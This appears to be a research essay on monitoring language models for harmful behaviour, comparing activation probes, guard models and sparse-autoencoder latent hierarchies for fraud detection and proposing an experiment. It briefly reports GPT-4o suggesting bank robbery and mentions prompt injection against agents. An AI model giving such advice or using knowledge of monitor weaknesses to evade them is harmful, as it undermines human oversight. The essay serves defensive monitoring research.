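Probes usually learn from labels on requests, but the harm comes from what the model says or does. In *Latent Safety Probes*, a Fujitsu study, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes that classify requests well also detect harmful behaviour. They tested models from four families and used other language models to judge whether each answer was safe. The table shows AUROC for the scenario they studied most closely, in which they varied whether a request appeared to be part of an evaluation.

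| Detector | Harmful request | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Highest score of three guard models | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Best single guard model | 0.965 | 0.842 |

The probes recognised harmful requests very well but were much worse at predicting unsafe answers, where the guard models, which were given the answer, did slightly better. How good the probes looked depended heavily on the baseline. They appeared to lead a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385. In another scenario, which changed the persona in the conversation, answer length alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995.

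Li and colleagues found two flaws in how they had produced these figures. The numbering of the test items revealed some of the labels, and the same requests could appear in both the training and test data. They therefore ran a second study without these flaws and trained new probes directly on whether the answer was safe. These probes read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and reached 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen3. Among harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still reached 0.973, so it was not just recognising harmful requests.

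In one case, a user asked for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model declined. The probe for harmful requests correctly gave a high score, 0.998, and the probe for unsafe answers correctly gave a low one, 0.069.

The new probes read the same position where Mishra and colleagues found the model's decision to refuse, and they may well rely on that decision. This would help a monitor predict the model's answer, which depends on the decision, but would weaken a monitor meant to check the request independently of the model.

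Harmful requests and harmful answers can each occur without the other. A model can refuse a harmful request, and GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who only needed money. Neither concept can therefore be the parent of the other in a hierarchy, and a single node for "fraud" would mix cases where a user asks for help with fraud and cases where the model commits it.

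## How a monitor would use a hierarchy and what it would gain

A monitor with a record that phishing is a kind of fraud could use that record in four ways. It could raise a fraud alarm whenever the phishing latent is active. It could send a conversation for review when the phishing latent is active but the fraud latent isn't. It could classify an unfamiliar scam as fraud without naming a type, and do the same for a familiar scam when the evidence doesn't show which type it is. Researchers in genetics and image recognition have tested versions of these rules. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study of whether any of the rules catches more harmful behaviour than a monitor without a hierarchy at the same false alarm rate.

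### Raising the alarm for any descendant

Under the simplest rule, the monitor raises a fraud alarm if any latent below fraud in the hierarchy activates above its own threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows the cost in false alarms. Of a million conversations, 100 are fraudulent. The fraud latent catches 60 of these and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which means about 5,000 false alarms. Adding 20 child latents, each with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, raises the catch to 92. If the latents' false alarms are independent, the share of harmless conversations that trigger at least one latent is

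1 − 0.995 × 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.044

or about 44,000 conversations. The 32 extra frauds cost about 1,200 false alarms each, compared with 83 for each fraud that the parent caught alone. Independence is close to the worst case, since the total can't exceed the sum of the rates, 4.5%. It would be lower if the same honest bank letters triggered many of the latents.

To hold the total to 1% without changing the fraud latent, each child would need a false alarm rate of about 0.025% per conversation, an eighth of the original. If all 21 latents had the same rate, each could have a rate of about 0.05%. In conversations of 1,000 tokens, a child at 0.025% could pass its threshold on only about one harmless token in four million.

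Stricter thresholds also miss more frauds, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate constant. The table does this under the further assumptions that scores follow bell curves of equal width on fraudulent and harmless conversations, and that each fraud the parent misses belongs to one child, which catches 80% of such frauds at its original threshold.

| Monitor | False alarm rate | False alarms | Frauds caught |
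|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud latent | 0.5% | 5,000 | 60 |
| Fraud latent, lower threshold | 1% | 10,000 | 69 |
| Fraud latent and 20 stricter children | 1% | 10,000 | 84 |
| Fraud latent, much lower threshold | 4.4% | 44,000 | 87 |
| Fraud latent and 20 original children | 4.4% | 44,000 | 92 |

Most of the rise from 60 to 92 frauds caught comes from allowing more false alarms, because the fraud latent alone would catch 87 at the same false-alarm rate. The child latents help more at a 1% false-alarm rate, where they raise the number caught from 69 to 84. A fraud latent with absorption might do worse than the table suggests, because its value is zero on the absorbed frauds and no positive threshold would catch them. But a linear probe that caught 84 frauds at a 1% false-alarm rate would match the hierarchy without any child latents.

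Geneticists have compared flat and hierarchical predictions. The Human Phenotype Ontology arranges about 11,000 signs and symptoms of disease in a graph where a term can have several parents. A gene associated with one term is also associated with every term above it. In *Prediction of Human Phenotype Ontology terms by means of hierarchical ensemble methods*, Notaro, Schubach and colleagues (2017) trained a separate classifier for each term and then corrected the scores in two passes. The upward pass averages each parent's score with those of any children that score higher. The downward pass lowers the score of any child that still scores higher than one of its parents.

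For example, suppose fraud scores 0.2, impersonation 0.7 and phishing 0.9. The upward pass raises fraud to 0.55 and impersonation to 0.8, and the downward pass then lowers phishing to 0.55. The alarm rule is a yes-or-no version of using the maximum instead of the average. Notaro and colleagues note that using the maximum would probably find more true cases but lower precision.

The benefit depended on the type of flat classifier. In the ontology's largest branch, the best variant raised F1 from 0.30 to 0.40 for one type but only from 0.42 to 0.44 for another. On genes that curators annotated after the training data was fixed, it raised F1 from 0.377 to 0.383, and the difference on a second measure was not significant. If fraud detection behaves similarly, a hierarchy would add little to a good set of flat detectors.

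### Flagging a child without its parent

With perfect detectors, the phishing latent would never be active while the fraud latent is inactive. When this happens, the fraud latent may have missed a case of fraud, the phishing latent may have responded to something harmless, or the link between them may be wrong.

The hierarchy can't show which explanation is right. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* describes how positive labels spread from child to parent and negative labels from parent to child. Here, the first rule would label the message as fraud, and the second would rule out phishing. Choosing between them requires knowing which of the two latents is more reliable on this kind of message.

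These mismatches may be too common in ordinary SAEs to serve as alarms. In the wide Top-K SAE that Zhang and colleagues examined at an L0 of 40, the parent was inactive in 59% of the cases where a child was active. H-SAEs and Tree SAEs are designed so that such mismatches never occur.

Harmless changes in formatting could also cause mismatches. Using 1,000 prompts, Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared changes to the context or format around a request with small edits to its wording or punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changes to context and format shifted the latents more than small edits did. The shifts were also repeatable. On new variants of the same kind, the latents Mei and Ma had selected moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool.

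Mei and Ma then trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the latents. They looked at prompts that a classifier got right in their original form, some of which it got wrong in at least two of ten altered versions. The classifier's margin on the original prompt predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the measured shifts raised the AUROC to 0.935 and 0.958.

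The study doesn't cover pairs of parent and child latents. But if a format weakened the fraud latent and left the phishing latent unchanged, the rule would flag a request whose meaning had not changed. A monitor would therefore need a measured rate of disagreement for each pair on harmless text in the same format, and would flag only unusual disagreements. The rule may work better as a maintenance check, since frequent disagreement in a pair shows where the fraud latent needs a replacement.

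### Falling back to the parent

New scams will appear that no child latent covers. A monitor could still classify them as fraud if they share enough with the known kinds. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) proposed this for images, assigning an object of an unknown class to the closest known class above it in the hierarchy. This requires a parent with at least two known children. If phishing were the only known kind of fraud, the fraud and phishing detectors would learn from the same examples, so the monitor couldn't distinguish the two categories.

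Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, train one image classifier for each level of the hierarchy. Under each parent they add an "unknown type" option, for which they have no training examples, so they estimate its probability from the classifier's uncertainty:

P(unknown type | parent) = s / (s + Σp), with s = H + 1 − Σp

Here Σp is the total probability of the known children. H is the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1, and is high when the classifier gives the children similar probabilities.

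Suppose a monitor gives a message probabilities of 0.25 for phishing, 0.20 for a fake invoice and 0.15 for a romance scam. Then Σp is 0.60, H is about 1.08 and s is about 1.48. If the message is a fraud, the chance that it is an unknown type is 71%. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02, that chance would be 23%.

Wallin and colleagues removed some classes from three image collections before training, then tested whether the system placed them under the right parent. It did so for 23–36% of the unseen classes, averaged so that each class counted equally. Accuracy on the known classes fell, for example from 72% to 58% on a collection of plants and animals, because the system sometimes stopped at the parent when it should have named the child. These errors matter less for an alarm, because the answers for unseen classes were on average only 1.1 to 1.5 links from the right place, and a monitor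 that mistook a new scam for a fake invoice would still report fraud.

Another result from Wallin and colleagues supports training a detector directly on the parent class. They compared classifiers trained on broad labels with the summed probabilities of a classifier trained on narrow ones. At the correct level, the broad classifiers placed 67–77% of the unseen images correctly, compared with 50–74% for the summed probabilities. A probe trained on all known frauds as a single class might therefore recognise a new scam better than a collection of narrow detectors. Wallin and colleagues caution that their method can't work if an unseen class doesn't look like its siblings.

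Text classification can use the same fallback. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts social media posts about harm from AI into a two-level hierarchy. A language model first checks a post against every narrow category within a theme, and considers the theme itself only if none fits. This doesn't help when the hierarchy lacks a suitable theme as well. The study built its categories from the posts alone, and they fully covered 13 of the 24 categories in an expert list of AI risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3.

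### Reporting only as much detail as the evidence supports

A classifier might give a message probabilities of 0.40 for phishing, 0.30 for a fake invoice, 0.25 for a romance scam and 0.05 for something harmless. If each type needs 0.90 to raise an alarm, a flat monitor raises none, although the probability of fraud is 0.95. The method in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) starts at the most probable type and moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a category whose total probability meets the threshold. In the paper's medical example, the classifier reports "malignant" instead of giving no answer when a scan could equally well show any of three malignant tumours.

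In tests on 1,115 image classifiers, the rule's error, averaged over all levels of detail, was about 15% lower than that of a rule that either names a specific class or gives no answer. The paper also developed a way to set the threshold. For each of n labelled examples, the method finds the lowest threshold that makes the answer correct. It then sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 examples and a target accuracy of 90%, this is the 90th value.

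The guarantee behind this method holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and new scams may not. The rule also needs probabilities, but SAE latents have only activation strengths. It needs types that exclude each other as well, but a message can be both a romance scam and a phishing attempt. Since phishing has two parents, the monitor would also need a way to choose between moving up to fraud and moving up to impersonation.

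### Why a probe is enough for many known harms

The case for a hierarchy started with absorption, but *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the standard measure counts absorption only where a linear probe still detects the concept. The measure doesn't prove that probes detect fraud reliably, because it leaves out cases that both the latent and the probe miss. But where labelled examples exist, absorption is a reason to use a probe instead of the latent, and not by itself a reason to add a hierarchy.

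*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A probe on the model's activations was 100% accurate on data like its training data, and a probe on SAE latents was 93–100% accurate. The study still used the latents because its goal was to inspect and change what the model had learned.

The hierarchy may not contain the links a monitor needs. In the lattice study, almost none of the absorbing latents were below the parent whose cases they took over, so an alarm rule that follows the lattice downwards would miss them.

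Narrow detectors for fraud may also respond mainly to the topic. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 categories of harm in three language models and removed the part that each direction shared with harm in general. They then added the remainder to the models' activations on harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. The models often changed their answer to yes for hate and adult content, but there was little or no effect for fraud. These models therefore seem to distinguish fraud from other harms mostly by its subject matter. A fraud detector built on that difference could react as strongly to a bank's advice about scams as to a scam.

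Dividing a detector into parts can still help. *SafeSwitch* (2025) predicts unsafe answers in two stages, one of which predicts whether the model will comply with the request, and reports that this division makes it more accurate than a single probe. But an unsafe answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies, and neither condition is a kind of the other. The result supports splitting a complicated target into its conditions, which doesn't require a concept hierarchy.

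### Harms that nobody has labelled

Training a probe requires examples, so nobody can train one for a harm they haven't thought of. The case for SAEs is strongest for these harms. Peng and colleagues' position paper divides tasks by whether the concept is known at the start. SAEs have done poorly at detecting, steering and removing concepts that someone has already specified. They have done better at discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on headlines.

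Their procedure for the headlines trains an SAE on the texts, selects latents that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. People can then label the texts for the described concept and check whether it predicts clicks, after which they no longer need the latent. An unreliable latent therefore does less damage in discovery than in detection, because the check can expose the error before anyone relies on it. In another example they cite, researchers applied SAEs to data about which chatbot answers people prefer and found that people tended to choose toxic answers over the alternatives.

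A safety team could use a hierarchy in the same way. Someone browsing the latents under fraud might notice one for an unfamiliar scheme, read the conversations that activate it, label some of them and train a probe on them. The hierarchy would narrow the search, and the team could then monitor live traffic with the probe, without running any of the four alarm rules.

This argument has two gaps. First, Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it answers their question, even if the concept is familiar. A harm that nobody has imagined is a harder case. Second, their procedure needs an outcome to predict, such as clicks. A safety team could use complaints or account bans, but these mostly record harms that someone has already noticed.

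The search also works only if the hierarchy leads people to the right place. In the lattice study, only 5% of the latents chosen to represent a letter matched it, and Cao and colleagues showed that a child can be unrelated to its supposed parent even if it is active only when the parent is. Plausible descriptions aren't enough to establish that two latents are parent and child. For example, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one latent at layer 25 of a language model that covers a broad range of harms, and another at the same layer that covers disinformation and damage to reputations. These descriptions don't show whether the broad latent is active whenever the narrow one is.

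Peng and colleagues could reply that a safety team can check each discovery afterwards. This works for what the team finds, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a harm that has no latent or whose latent is in the wrong branch.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The closest existing comparison is in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which monitors for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to try to take control of an AI agent. It trains probes on raw activations and on the latents of several SAEs, including a flat BatchTopK design and a Matryoshka design, and tests them up to 350 tokens after the untrusted text ends. None of these probes uses links between parent and child latents, so the comparison can show which latents hold more information about an attack, but not whether a monitor gains from knowing how they are related.

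A direct test could start from the 55 kinds of harm that Shah and colleagues took from the CatQA dataset. CatQA puts identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting under "fraud and deception". Researchers would remove one kind, say phishing, build every monitor from the other four, and measure how much phishing each monitor catches. They would then repeat this for the other kinds.

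The categories overlap, which could spoil the test. CatQA puts "scamming" under fraud, but employment and investment scams under economic harm. Anyone who holds out scamming also has to remove those from the training data, or the monitors will have been trained on scams. *Shieldstral* (2026) avoids such overlaps by using a three-level tree of 52 narrow classes and assigning each text to exactly one. This makes it a cleaner test of a tree, but excludes harms with two parents, which are the main reason to prefer a lattice.

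Each monitor in the comparison would answer a different question:

| Monitor | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fraud latent alone | How much the parent misses |
| Fraud latent and its descendants | What the hierarchy catches |
| Fraud latent and descendants from shuffled links | Whether any extra latents would do |
| Flat set of latents, chosen with labels | Whether the links matter |
| Linear probe for fraud | Whether an SAE is needed |
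| Text classifier | Whether activations are needed |
| The model's own refusals | Whether a monitor is needed |

The shuffled links are modeled on the random sibling groups that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used to check their measure of hierarchy. Each shuffled set should contain as many latents as the real one, with similar activation rates. The researchers should also finalize the hierarchy before anyone sees the held-out kind of fraud.

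All the monitors need the same false alarm rate, which depends on the harmless conversations chosen for the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) separates everyday requests from harmless ones that closely resemble a particular harm, because the two produce different kinds of false alarm. The test should include both kinds of request, with separate results for each. The prompts of Park, Jeong and colleagues suit the second kind, since they pair a request for a fake invoice scheme with one for a clean invoice process.

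Mishra and colleagues provide a way to compare each monitor with the model's refusals. If the model refuses a share π of the harmful prompts, and the monitor catches a share h₁ of those it refused and h₂ of those it answered, then at equal false alarm rates the monitor's gain is

−π(1 − h₁) + (1 − π)h₂

If the model refuses 32% of the prompts, and the monitor catches 90% of those and 15% of the ones the model answers, the gain is 7 percentage points. The answered prompts it catches are 10.2% of the total, and the refused prompts it misses are 3.2%. Only the answered prompts can produce a gain, so the researchers would also need to read those answers and check whether they were harmful.

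The test would have to be large. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, about 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 100 false alarms. Setting a child's threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.025% with the same precision would take 400,000 conversations. Park, Jeong and colleagues used 20 pairs of prompts for each kind of harm. With so few, even the difference between 84% and 69% in the invented example could easily be chance. A few hundred held-out cases of each kind would be safer. The test would also need more than prompts, because the harm may be in what the model does. For that, *HarmThoughts* (2026) has a small hierarchy of steps in a model's reasoning, which puts "obfuscation", for example, under "concealing harm".

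If the hierarchy beat the fraud latent but not the probe, it would fix a weakness of SAEs without improving monitoring. If it did no better than a hierarchy with shuffled links, any gain over the fraud latent would come from reading more latents. To justify its use in live monitoring, it would have to beat the probe on kinds of fraud absent from the data used to build either one, across several models and training runs.

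Even this experiment gives every monitor the parent concept, so it doesn't test discovery. To test discovery, researchers could plant an unfamiliar scheme in a large set of ordinary conversations. One group of analysts would search with the hierarchy, another with a flat list of the same latents, and a third with clusters of conversations like those Clio produces. The researchers would compare how many analysts in each group found the scheme, how long they took, and how many harmless patterns they reported.
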